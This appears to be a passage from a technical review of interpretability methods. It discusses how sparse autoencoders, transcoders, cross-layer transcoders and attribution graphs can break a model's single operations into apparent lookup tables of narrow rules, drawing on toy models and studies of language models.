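*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) measured how much grouping recovers, using artificial data with 128 known features, half of them curved. On average, a single SAE feature explained 36% of the variation in the true feature it best matched. Grouping the SAE features afterwards raised this to 60–65%, but only to 41–59% when the true features tended to occur together, as they presumably do in language.

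Block-sparse featurizers, which switch whole groups of directions on and off from the start, reached 77% on both kinds of data. The SAE of Dalili and Mahdavi also works with groups. In Mistral-7B, where the months lie on a ring, they selected 77 features of an ordinary SAE for their response to month names, but only 8 of their own groups. In GPT-2, they tested whether the groups or features that best detect a family, such as weekdays, also show which member is present. A single group did so 86% of the time, compared with 69% for the best set of up to six ordinary features. However, their SAE's reconstruction was slightly worse, and a language model was less able to describe in words what the groups respond to.

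Grouping could also make separate things look like one. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) reports that some learned groups mix unrelated content.

### Counting characters in a line

To predict where each line ends in text with a fixed line width, a model must track how many characters the line already contains, although its input tokens don't come with a length. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose they had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

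The researchers began with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Of its ten million features, ten tracked the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges grew wider at higher counts. At most counts, two of the ten were active. Someone who stopped there could have reported ten rules, each for a different range of line lengths.

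The team then averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which formed a single twisting curve within those dimensions. A reconstruction from the ten features alone followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the features' directions. To check that the model uses the curve, the team replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count, changing only these six dimensions. This changed whether the model started a new line.

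The comparison with line width is the clearest example of how one operation can look like many rules. In the attribution graph, a feature for "the previous line had 40 to 60 characters" interacts with a feature for "this line has 35 to 50 so far", and together they indicate that the line is about to end. Each combination of width range and count range adds another such interaction, and the full list would look like a lookup table. Geometrically, an attention head applies a single rotation to the count curve, which lines up each count with a slightly larger line width. For any width, the head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the count is just below that width.

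The mechanism is still messier than a textbook algorithm. Several heads make the comparison, each with a different offset, and the model gets finer resolution by adding their outputs. The count is also a sum of rough estimates. Each counting head works from the number of tokens and an average token length of about four characters, then corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. The heads apply these estimates in the same way to every line, whatever its length or subject. So even if the estimates are called heuristics, the heads are closer, by the definition used here, to an imprecise general algorithm than to a set of narrow rules.

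Gurnee and colleagues describe the features and the curve as dual. The activity of the ten features determines a position on the curve, and a position on the curve determines the activity of the features. Interactions between features likewise correspond to rotations of the curve. But the description in terms of features is longer. Cutting the model into many small pieces imposes what they call a "complexity tax", meaning that the resulting account is true but needlessly complicated. In this case, finding the curve removed much of the needless complexity.

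They also say the features led them to the curve. They had first tried probes and patching without any features and made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They came to suspect a curve because several counting features were often active at once, at different strengths.

Crosscoders of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges, so larger crosscoders don't seem to keep splitting this manifold into finer pieces, as Michaud and colleagues feared they might. Some splitting did occur. For example, three features cover roughly the same 20 to 45 characters but respond differently depending on the line width. Researchers often take it as a good sign when separate dictionaries find the same features, but this can mislead. Here the dictionaries agreed on ten ranges even though the network represents the count as one curve.

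### Quantities without a neat curve

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in three smaller models (two versions of Gemma 2 and one of Qwen3). They examined how deeply a bracket is nested, how far a line of Python code is indented, the row and column of a table cell, and the order of magnitude of a number. For bracket depth and table columns, a single dimension captured more than 90% of the variation among the average activations. Indentation took two or three dimensions and table rows one to four, depending on the model. Order of magnitude took four or five, and the averages followed no clear order.

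Even for the neat cases, the evidence is weaker than for the character count. In the Gemma layer that Bassi and Tomar plot for brackets, depth 0 has a separate direction, while depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction. One dimension could capture most of the variation by separating depth 0 from the rest. Probes for bracket depth also classified more than 99% of their training examples correctly, but only 53% to 57% of new examples.

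Of the 20 features that varied most with order of magnitude, up to 12 were selective, meaning that each had a sharp peak. None of the 20 rose or fell steadily with magnitude, which Bassi and Tomar count as a sign of disorder. But tiles in the middle of a curve wouldn't be steady either, since they rise and then fall. The features' erratic responses, with no orderly progression from one feature to the next, are better evidence of disorder.

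Narrow features with no visible curve behind them might be separate detectors, so this result is evidence against treating every family of selective features as a tiled manifold. But averaging over all the texts in which a number appears could also hide a structure that depends on context. The team altered the relevant dimensions but measured the effect on a probe, not on what the model wrote, so it remains unclear which of these representations the models use.

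### Splitting and absorption

SAEs also split categories that aren't based on a continuous quantity. In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. For example, it might replace a punctuation feature with separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for Gemma 2 that had one feature for tokens starting with an uppercase L and another for those starting with a lowercase l.

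*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes an idealised split in which the narrow features all keep the broad feature's direction and divide its inputs among themselves, so their contributions add up to exactly what the broad feature contributed. This split doesn't lower the loss, because one feature is still active with the same strength. The loss falls only if the narrow features can point in slightly different directions and so reconstruct their own inputs better. Chanin and colleagues don't consider splitting a problem in itself, since the parts are easy to recognise.

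They are more worried about absorption, their term for when a broad feature is inactive on some inputs it should cover because a narrower feature represents it there instead. Suppose a network has one direction for "starts with S" and another, at right angles to it, for the word "short". Both should be active on "short". An SAE can use one active feature instead of two by adding the S direction to its "short" feature and leaving the general S feature inactive on that word. If both directions have strength 1, the L1 penalty falls from 2λ to 1.41λ, and the reconstruction is still perfect.

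In a toy model with four features, the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature could occur only together with another.

It also happened in Gemma 2. One SAE feature seemed to detect tokens that start with S but was inactive on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The second feature's direction overlapped with the direction of a probe for S only about a fifth as much as the first feature's did, but the second feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Ablating it affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other feature. After the team removed the part of it along the probe's direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

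Someone who read only the SAE's features would conclude that the network has a rule for words starting with S, with exceptions, and a separately stored fact about "short". The intervention suggests that the network uses one direction for all these words, including "short". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the several hundred SAEs they tested. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports average absorption rates of up to about 35%, rising as SAEs get larger and sparser. It also notes that these rates are measured against a probe's direction, not the model's own units, and that the intervention establishes absorption for only one feature in one SAE.

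Absorption can't explain the gaps in Nikankin and colleagues' heuristic neurons, because their study didn't use an SAE. But absorption can cause similar gaps in SAE features, so a gap in an SAE feature is weak evidence that the network's own rule has gaps.

### Tiles as local coordinates

Arguably, none of this makes SAE features false. Bhalla and colleagues point out that if an SAE reconstructs activations well, its features must preserve the geometry, however they arrange it. Gurnee and colleagues describe their ten features as "approximate local coordinates" on the curve, with each feature covering a part that overlaps with others. In the terms of Olah's note on faithfulness, such a description would be true but not simple.

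That defence works well when tiles overlap. If two neighbouring features are active, their relative strengths show where a point lies between them, which is how ten features could represent 150 counts. The defence works less well when only one feature is active, because the activation of a single tile on the circle is cos δ, which is the same on both sides of the tile's centre. With sixteen tiles, the reconstruction can then be off by up to 11 degrees, so the SAE has lost information that the network had.

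Absorption fits the defence only in part, because an explanation can be accurate as a whole even if the description of a single feature is wrong. The features still add up to the right activation on "short", but the one naturally labelled "starts with S" is not active on every word that starts with S.

An SAE, unlike a transcoder, describes only states, so its tiles can't misrepresent the steps between them. The mistake arises when a researcher treats each tile as a rule, and interventions don't necessarily correct it, as with the dial's neurons. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that changing a single tile also pushes the activation off the curve, to values the network never normally produces, which might be why steering a model with single features often works poorly.

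*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) measured simplicity as the amount of information needed to describe a vision model's activations to a given accuracy. Groups of directions gave shorter descriptions than single directions did, and the concepts the groups recovered typically had two to four dimensions.

Fel and colleagues then returned to InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network with a well-known family of neurons that each detect curved edges at a particular orientation. They found that these neurons, which researchers had described one by one, all read from a single continuous manifold of curves.

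## How can circuit tracing report a lookup table that the model does not use?

Circuit tracing builds its attribution graphs from transcoders, which are meant to capture the steps of a network's computation as well as its states. An SAE is meant to capture only the states, so an attribution graph is a stronger claim about the network. Olah writes that researchers, himself included, underestimated how big a change this was when transcoders came into use in 2024. But a transcoder can predict a layer's output accurately, using features that are each easy to interpret, and still compute that output by steps the layer never takes.

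On ordinary text, the two sets of steps give nearly the same results because training rewards this. Researchers have therefore studied toy models whose true steps they know. In one, a transcoder memorises a single input. In another, a CLT replaces a two-step computation with a lookup table.

### A unit that memorises one input

Olah's example is a layer that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. A ReLU unit returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so two units per number do the job exactly:

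|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

For −0.4, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. The layer handles each number separately and does the same thing for every input, so it runs a general algorithm.

Olah trained transcoders to imitate this layer, with a penalty for having many active features. When each number in the training data was either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1, the transcoder recovered the layer's two units per number almost exactly. He then repeated one input in the training data, which had 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. At a repetition rate of 5%, the transcoder added a unit that has no counterpart in the original layer. This unit responds to the repeated input and produces the whole output for it at once. Olah calls such a unit a datapoint feature.

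The memorising unit appears because of the sparsity penalty. The general solution needs three active units for the repeated input, one for each 1, whereas the memorising unit can handle that input alone. This reduces total activity only if the three general units stay off, and Olah found that their directions had shifted to keep them off.

Made-up weights show how this affects other inputs. Suppose the memorising unit adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2, applies a ReLU and writes the result to all three places. It correctly writes 1 in each place for the repeated input. Suppose also that the general unit for the first number now responds to that number minus the sum of the second and third, and that the units for the other two change in the same way. The general units still give the right answer when one of the three numbers is positive and the others are 0. But if all three numbers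 are 0.5, every unit is off, so the transcoder returns 0 in each place, while the layer returns 0.5.

Datapoint features formed only when the training data repeated an input and the objective rewarded sparsity. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the two. The text used to train language models is full of repeated passages, such as licences and legal notices, so real transcoders probably meet both conditions. But language models also memorise some of these passages, and a datapoint feature is the correct description when they do. Finding a datapoint feature in a real model therefore doesn't show whether the model or the transcoder memorised the passage.

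### Comparing slopes as well as outputs

As a remedy, Olah proposes making the transcoder match the layer's Jacobian as well as its output. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes per small change in each input. In a layer of ReLU units, each active unit adds a pattern to this table made from its input and output weights. The Jacobian therefore contains information about the layer's mechanism that the output alone doesn't.

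On the repeated input, nudging any of the first three numbers in the absolute-value layer changes only the matching output, so the table for those numbers has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. In the transcoder with the made-up weights above, nudging any of the three changes all three outputs by the size of the nudge, so all nine entries are 1. Raising the first number slightly and lowering the second by the same amount changes the layer's first two outputs but not the transcoder's.

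Jacobian matching adds a penalty for the squared difference between the two tables. Computing full tables for a real layer would be very expensive, but comparing their effects on random nudges *v* gives the same result on average, up to a constant factor:

penalty = average over *v* of ‖*J*(layer) *v* − *J*(transcoder) *v*‖².

In the toy model this removed the datapoint feature, though the general units used on the repeated input remained slightly off their proper directions.

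Olah himself points out weaknesses in this remedy. A transcoder could match the Jacobian artificially by using units with large weights and very high thresholds. Such a unit has a steep slope while it is barely active, so it can correct the Jacobian while barely reducing sparsity. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a model in superposition spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things, the Jacobian contains one strong direction for the feature and nine weak ones caused by the sharing. A good explanation should leave out the weak ones. Nobody knows how much of a real layer's Jacobian consists of these weak directions, so it isn't clear how closely a faithful transcoder should match it.

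### Trained transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured how closely the Jacobians of real transcoders match those of the original layers. In a late layer of the language model Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3, where 1 would mean identical patterns and 0 unrelated ones. Almost all of this came from "neuron features", each of which closely copies the input and output weights of a single neuron in the original layer. These features alone also scored about 0.3, and the remaining features scored about 0.05.

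A transcoder with 50 active features can't score very well on this measure, because its Jacobian can vary in at most 50 independent directions and the layer's varies in many more. But this limit doesn't explain why the features that match no neuron contribute so little.

They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In the largest pair, with about a million features each, only 22,000 features from one run had a close match in the other. These accounted for 14% of the activity, and about half of them were neuron features. In one kind of transcoder, the unmatched features had often barely moved from their random starting directions. This instability is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than the Jacobians are, because different features could jointly carry the same information, as SAE features do when they divide up a manifold in different ways.

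Shabalin and Piotrowski tested a cruder substitute, keeping only the most active neurons in each layer and training a single linear correction for their combined output. This reproduced the layers' outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but it came closer to the model's own next-token probabilities. Some of the transcoders' extra accuracy therefore seems irrelevant to what the model does.

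The transcoder isn't always the reason a feature is narrow, though. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of eight features that peak at a particular position in a line of text each followed the response curve of a single neuron. If those features divide a curve into narrow pieces, the model's own neurons had already divided it that way.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) found more favourable evidence for transcoders, using a language model whose true parts are known. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at once. They then trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer to see which would rediscover the neurons. The output directions of the transcoder's features had an average similarity of 0.71 to those of the closest neurons, compared with 0.47 for the SAE. The transcoder still matched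 the neurons better than the SAE when they allowed it four or sixteen active features instead of the correct eight.

So a method seems to stay closer to the network's real parts when it has to reproduce a computation rather than a state. But this layer already consists of thousands of narrow units, which are exactly what a transcoder is designed to find, so the experiment can't show what a transcoder does to a layer that applies one broad operation to every input.

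### A table that skips a step

A CLT has a further way to go wrong, because its features can write to later layers. Its prediction for the output of layer *l* adds up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

*ŷ*(*l*) = sum over *m* ≤ *l* of *W*(*m*→*l*) *a*(*m*),

where *a*(*m*) lists the feature activations in layer *m* and *W*(*m*→*l*) contains the directions in which those features write to layer *l*. These directions are the features' decoders, and each feature has a separate one for every layer it can reach.

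CLTs are designed this way because several layers in a row often strengthen the same feature, as if they were one large layer. Per-layer transcoders, which are trained on each layer separately, represent that feature repeatedly, while a CLT can represent it once. But a feature that is computed early and then persists can look much like a shortcut past the layers in between.

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a model in which the two are easy to tell apart. It computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. They set the weights by hand. The first layer has four neurons:

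*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1), *f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1), *g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1), *h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1).

The neuron *e* is 1 if *a* is true and *b* is false, *f* is 1 if *b* is true and *a* is false, and both neurons are 0 if *a* and *b* are equal. The neurons *g* and *h* do the same for *c* and *d*. The second layer has one neuron, *i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1), which is 1 only when *a* XOR *b* and *c* XOR *d* are both true. The model therefore takes two steps, and the second uses only the results of the first.

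The team trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but only eight of its features were active, all in the first layer. Four of these correspond to the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and each writes both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel any outputs that should not be there. Per-layer transcoders also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but their second layer read the four intermediate results and responded only when the expression was true, as in the model.

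An intervention shows that the model doesn't look up the answer directly from its inputs, although the CLT's circuit suggests that it does. If the first layer's results are erased before the second layer reads them, the model's answer is false for every input. According to the CLT, the second layer does nothing, so erasing those results should make no difference.

The usual scores for attribution graphs can't detect this. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) uses two of them, which measure how much of the influence on an output passes through features rather than through terms that correct for reconstruction error. The toy CLT has no reconstruction error, so it would get a perfect score on both even though its circuit leaves out half of the computation.

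A reader commenting on an earlier version of the study asked for inputs on which the CLT and the model give clearly different answers, such as values other than 1 and −1. For example, the table could consist of four units like ReLU(*a* − *b* + *c* − *d* − 3), which is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other fifteen. For the input (2, −1, 0, 0), the model's *e* is 2, so its answer is 1, but all four table units give 0. The trained CLT has different weights and might not fail on this particular input.

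The same reader cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The researchers wanted a circuit to match the model's method too, arguing that two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different methods. Another reader asked whether it matters that a CLT uses one layer if one layer can do the whole task. The researchers replied that a CLT is meant to show how the model solved the task, and this model solved it in two steps. Their stricter standard is the relevant one for deciding whether a model has a general algorithm, because a lookup table and an algorithm can give the same output for every input.

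### Why extra decoders are nearly free

A network with one very wide layer can approximate almost anything a deeper network computes, and a CLT whose early features write to all later layers is such a network. Lange and colleagues argue that the training objective removes much of the disadvantage of needing so many extra units, because it penalizes active features but puts very little penalty on the number of layers each one writes to.

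A TopK CLT fixes the number of active features, so a feature that writes to twenty layers counts the same as a feature that writes to one. The CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues have a penalty that grows with the size of a feature's decoders, but it treats those decoders as a single long vector, whose length grows only with the square root of the number of layers. If each decoder has length 1, one feature that writes to nine layers has a combined length of 3, while nine separate features that each write to one layer have a total of 9. The penalty also levels off for strong features, so their extra decoders add even less to it.

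The toy model supports the claim that extra decoders add little to the training penalty, but not the idea that lookup tables are always the sparser option. On average, only 1.25 of the model's own five neurons are active per input, whereas the CLT uses about two features. This is probably because the team rescaled the outputs so that each averaged zero, which makes "false" a non-zero value that some feature has to supply. Once first-layer features are active to supply it, having them also write the final answer adds less to the penalty than activating another feature in the second layer.

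Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the lengths of a feature's decoders separately, so that nine decoders of equal length would be penalized nine times as much as one. One reader had already tried this on CLTs for the Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. Either the square-root penalty is not the main cause, or extending a feature to more layers adds little to the penalty even without it. Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. That would rule out the longest shortcuts but would not have helped in the toy model, where the shortcut skips a single layer.

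### Do CLTs skip steps in language models?

If CLTs shift computation into early features, early layers should have more active features than later ones. In CLTs that Lange and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders that they trained jointly under otherwise matched conditions had similar numbers in every layer, so the imbalance doesn't come from the model's activations.

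The pattern is weaker in a larger model. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B with a fixed total of 360 active features per token, whose division among the layers was learned during training. Most of the middle layers received 12 to 14 each, and layer 16 received the most. The third layer received 13.8, although its output is easy to predict, while the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the low counts in the last layers partly to earlier features that write there. Early features therefore take over some of the late layers' work, but the middle layers keep a large share of the active features, and the work does not seem to collapse entirely into the first layer.

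Lange and colleagues also built attribution graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma-2-2B. With per-layer transcoders, the layers contributed about equally to the model's top prediction. With a CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from features in the first two layers. This is weaker evidence against the CLT than it seems, because the graph assigns all of a feature's output to the layer where the feature starts. A feature that the model does compute early and then keeps would also shift the total toward the early layers.

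Shabalin and Piotrowski examined two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature used its decoders for later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the model and layer. The non-neuron features had added little to the Jacobian in their other tests, so they suggest that connections across layers may not reflect the model's own computation. They call this evidence preliminary.

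A comparison of outputs shows no such difference. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tested both kinds of transcoder in an image model and reports that they performed very similarly when they replaced the model's MLP layers. Both did worse when they replaced all the layers for all parts of the image. But the toy model's CLT would also have passed a test of outputs.

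Mixing original and substitute layers is a more revealing test. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes adapters, sparse components that make a base language model behave like a version trained for reasoning. When the researchers removed one term from the training objective, the internal activations still closely matched the reasoning model's, but hybrids that mixed adapted layers with the reasoning model's own gave much less accurate predictions. Without that term, the adapted layers had apparently come to rely on one another's errors, which the good overall fit concealed.

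Other evidence suggests that attribution graphs do reflect steps the model uses. Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by pushing a model's activations in the direction of a feature and measuring how other features and the output responded. Across prompts, the responses generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations. A CLT that skipped most of a model's real steps should have failed these tests more often, but the tests cover only the features a researcher chose to push.

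### A known comparison and a software licence

GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Michael Hanna and others had already traced this ability to neurons that favour years above the starting year and suppress those below it, over a wide range of starting years. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested whether a CLT with about 590,000 features would find the same mechanism. (Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability.)

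Some of its features were much narrower than the neurons. One affected the predicted year only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714, and it promoted years from about 1710 to 1730. Another had an effect only for 1711. Goodfire says such features look "more like special-case lookups" than the neurons do, and suggests that other prompts would reveal many similar features for other ranges, which would form a table of narrow rules in place of a handful of broad ones.

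But Goodfire chose all the features using only the prompt about 1711, and notes that combining many prompts might have given a cleaner circuit. In ordinary text, the feature that seemed specific to 1711 was active before many kinds of small numbers. The study also didn't test whether the narrow features correspond to anything in GPT-2, so it shows that the two descriptions differ, but not how unfaithful the CLT's is.

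The tools disagree most strikingly about how Gemma-2-2B predicts the word "sell" in the MIT licence, a standard software licence that grants the right to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies of a program. In Lange and colleagues' study, the per-layer transcoders showed two groups of features working together. One group promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling", and the other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. On this account, the model uses its general knowledge of grammar, and its memory of the licence adds a targeted correction.

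The CLT's graph also contained features for "sell", but they connected mostly to features in the first two layers that identify individual words or are active on nearly everything. The team found no counterpart there to the features for lists of verbs. This graph suggests that the model simply looks up the next word of a memorised text.

To test whether the missing features were real, the researchers generated 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active in the expected places on 11 of the prompts with lists and on none of the others. When the researchers pushed the features in the opposite direction, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention changed the verb form in a made-up licence, which the model couldn't have memorised. This is good evidence that the model contains a general mechanism for verb forms that can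 affect the memorised text. It's weaker evidence that the model relies on the mechanism there, because pushing a feature can change an output that normally depends on something else.

Lange and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their results. The toy model has only 16 possible inputs, and with many more inputs a lookup table might need too many features to be worthwhile. In Gemma, nobody knows the true circuit. The model may really have memorised the licence with a shallow table, in which case the CLT is right and the per-layer transcoders show intermediate steps that don't exist. The comparison also used publicly available tools that different groups had trained differently, so the cross-layer design may not explain all of the disagreement. One reader thought the case showed only that this CLT had missed a feature in the middle layers. The researchers replied that they predict CLTs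 will miss such features.

They also mention that their CLTs do badly on memorised sequences. This doesn't fit easily with their theory, because those sequences ought to be the easiest for a tool that favours lookup tables.

### Replacing a table with a few operations

A more radical response is to break each layer into a different kind of piece. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues write in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, a preliminary report from Anthropic, that transcoders "shatter" a model's computation into extremely granular pieces, such as the group of addition features for cases like 6 + 9. They regard the resulting table as accurate in a sense, but say it misses structure in the model and would need an astronomical number of features to cover everything a large model computes.

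Their alternative, called a MOLT, predicts a layer's output from its input *x* as

*f*(*x*) = sum over *t* of φ(*e*ₜ · *x* − *b*ₜ) × (*U*ₜ*V*ₜ*x*).

The first factor is a switch that measures how far *x* points in the direction *e*ₜ, subtracts a threshold *b*ₜ and applies a nonlinear function φ. Most switches are off on any given input. The second factor multiplies *x* by a matrix, so what an active transform adds depends on the rest of the input, whereas an active transcoder feature always adds the same vector at varying strength.

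On the ten-position dial, adding 9 turns the pointer nine places whatever the first digit is, and a matrix can carry out that turn. A MOLT could therefore handle all 100 sums with ten transforms, one for each value of the second digit, whereas a table needs 100 entries. The single rule behind the ten turns would still not be explicit, but a researcher would be much more likely to notice it by comparing ten matrices than by looking through 100 stored answers.

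On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs were more accurate at a given sparsity than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computing power. The largest of those transcoders had about ten million features. The transcoders were improving more slowly with scale by that point, though Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that poor tuning might be the reason.

They also compared Jacobians in a smaller research model. At the same sparsity, the MOLTs matched the original layer's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did. The transcoders' match got worse as they grew, while the MOLTs' match was more stable. If this holds generally, training larger transcoders to get more accurate reconstructions could make them less faithful to the layer's computation. Part of the MOLTs' advantage comes from their design, because a single transform can act in as many as 512 independent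 directions and a transcoder feature in only one. A better match means that a MOLT's output responds to small changes in the input more like the layer's does. This is necessary for the MOLT to use the same steps as the layer, but it doesn't prove that the MOLT uses them.

*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) introduced a closely related design, the Mixture of Decoders, which was developed at the same time. It also switches on a few matrices per input, but saves space by building all of them from one shared matrix. Each of its tens of thousands of "experts" rescales the shared matrix's outputs differently. In four language models with up to 3 billion parameters, it gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than transcoders, and did about as well as them in tests of how specialised its parts are. However, the shared matrix and the units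 that feed into it stay active on every input, and the method doesn't break them down, so some of the computation may remain hidden there.

MOLTs are hard to interpret in a different way. It is usually easy to see when a transform is active. One responds to full stops, for example, and another to Spanish text. It is harder to establish what a transform does, because a matrix has no single output direction to label. Lindsey and colleagues listed the pairs of SAE features that each transform connects most strongly, but found the lists hard to interpret. They had more success tracing transforms on individual prompts, but many connections ran through transforms for common words such as "is", and the role of those transforms was unclear. In another case, a feature for France activated a feature for Paris through a transform specific to France, which is hardly more general than a stored fact.

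With larger pieces, someone could make the opposite mistake and count a bag of heuristics as a single operation. A transform that acts in hundreds of directions can contain many unrelated rules that happen to apply in the same contexts.

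## What is lost when each input is explained separately?

Even a transcoder that copied every step of a layer correctly could make one operation look like many rules. Researchers mostly use transcoders to explain one input at a time, and each explanation treats as constant some quantities that change from input to input.

### One product, nine rules

Most methods for explaining a single input are forms of local attribution. They replace the network with a linear approximation near that input, in which each part contributes its value times a fixed weight. The weight is a slope, such as an entry in the Jacobian.

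Suppose part of a network multiplies two numbers, *a* and *b*. The slope of *ab* with respect to *a* is *b*, so the local explanation is "multiply *a* by 4" when *b* is 4 and "multiply *a* by 7" when *b* is 7. If *b* can be any whole number from 1 to 9, someone who explains one input at a time will end up with nine rules for one operation. Each rule is correct for its value of *b*, but none shows that the multiplier comes from *b*.

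If *a* changes by δ and *b* changes by ε, the new product is

(*a* + δ)(*b* + ε) = *ab* + *b*δ + *a*ε + δε.

A linear account keeps the first three terms and drops the last. Starting from 3 × 4, it correctly gives 20 for 5 × 4, but for 5 × 6 it gives 12 + 8 + 6 = 26 instead of 30. The missing 4 comes from the interaction between the two changes, which distinguishes multiplication from addition.

Dividing credit for the answer between the inputs is also awkward. When the network multiplies 3 by 4, multiplying each number by its slope credits both with 12, so the credits add up to twice the product. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system that traces and describes circuits automatically, corrects for this by halving the slopes wherever two quantities are multiplied. Each number then gets 6 and the total is right, but a network that added 6 and 6 would give the same two contributions.

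Turning the ten-position dial involves products of this kind. If the pointer is at (*x*, *y*), turning it by an angle φ moves it to

(*x* cos φ − *y* sin φ, *x* sin φ + *y* cos φ).

The second digit sets φ. When φ is fixed, the weights on *x* and *y* are constants, and they are different for each of the ten possible second digits.

Networks of ReLU units have the same problem in another form. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network is a single linear map, but it becomes a different map whenever a unit switches. For example, eight ReLU units are enough to square any whole number from 0 to 9:

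*x*² = *x* + 2 [ReLU(*x* − 1) + ReLU(*x* − 2) + … + ReLU(*x* − 8)].

When *x* is between 3 and 4, three of the units are active and the network computes 7*x* − 12. When *x* is between 8 and 9, all eight are active and it computes 17*x* − 72. There are nine such pieces. These two rules look unrelated until we see that the units differ only in their thresholds. A layer of a language model has thousands of units, so practically every input may have its own linear map.

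### What an attribution graph holds constant

Ameisen and colleagues make their attribution graphs linear on purpose, because it gives every contribution a definite size. They run the model on one prompt and record how strongly each attention head attends to each position. They also record the divisors in the normalisation steps, which rescale the residual stream. Then they freeze all these values and put the CLT in place of the MLP layers. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

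*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*),

where *a*(*s*) is the source's activation and *w*(*s*→*t*) is a local weight that adds up all the linear paths between the two features. The target's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to models that also process images, describes the result as linear only around the input in question.

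Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the linear version approximates the model by making the same small changes in both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over further layers. The effects differed more in size than in direction, which the team suspects is due to the missing normalisation. The CLT may also cause some of the mismatch.

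Freezing attention leaves out more. An attention head computes its output by multiplying information from each earlier position by how strongly it attends to that position. Both factors depend on the prompt, so freezing the attention strengths is like holding *b* at 4.

Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". Induction heads can do this by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying whatever followed it. But the attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains only direct links from features for "Sally" to features that promote "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. A graph for a text about Uncle Bob would presumably link "Bob" to "Bob". A collection of such graphs would look like a separate rule for each name, although one copying rule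 covers them all.

The same gap appears in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The team looked further and found three features that are active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features matter.

A graph also leaves out features that are inactive on its prompt, even if their inactivity explains the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are active unless the model recognises the person or thing the prompt asks about. The researchers found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. The Jordan graph alone would not have shown the "can't answer" features, which are suppressed on that prompt.

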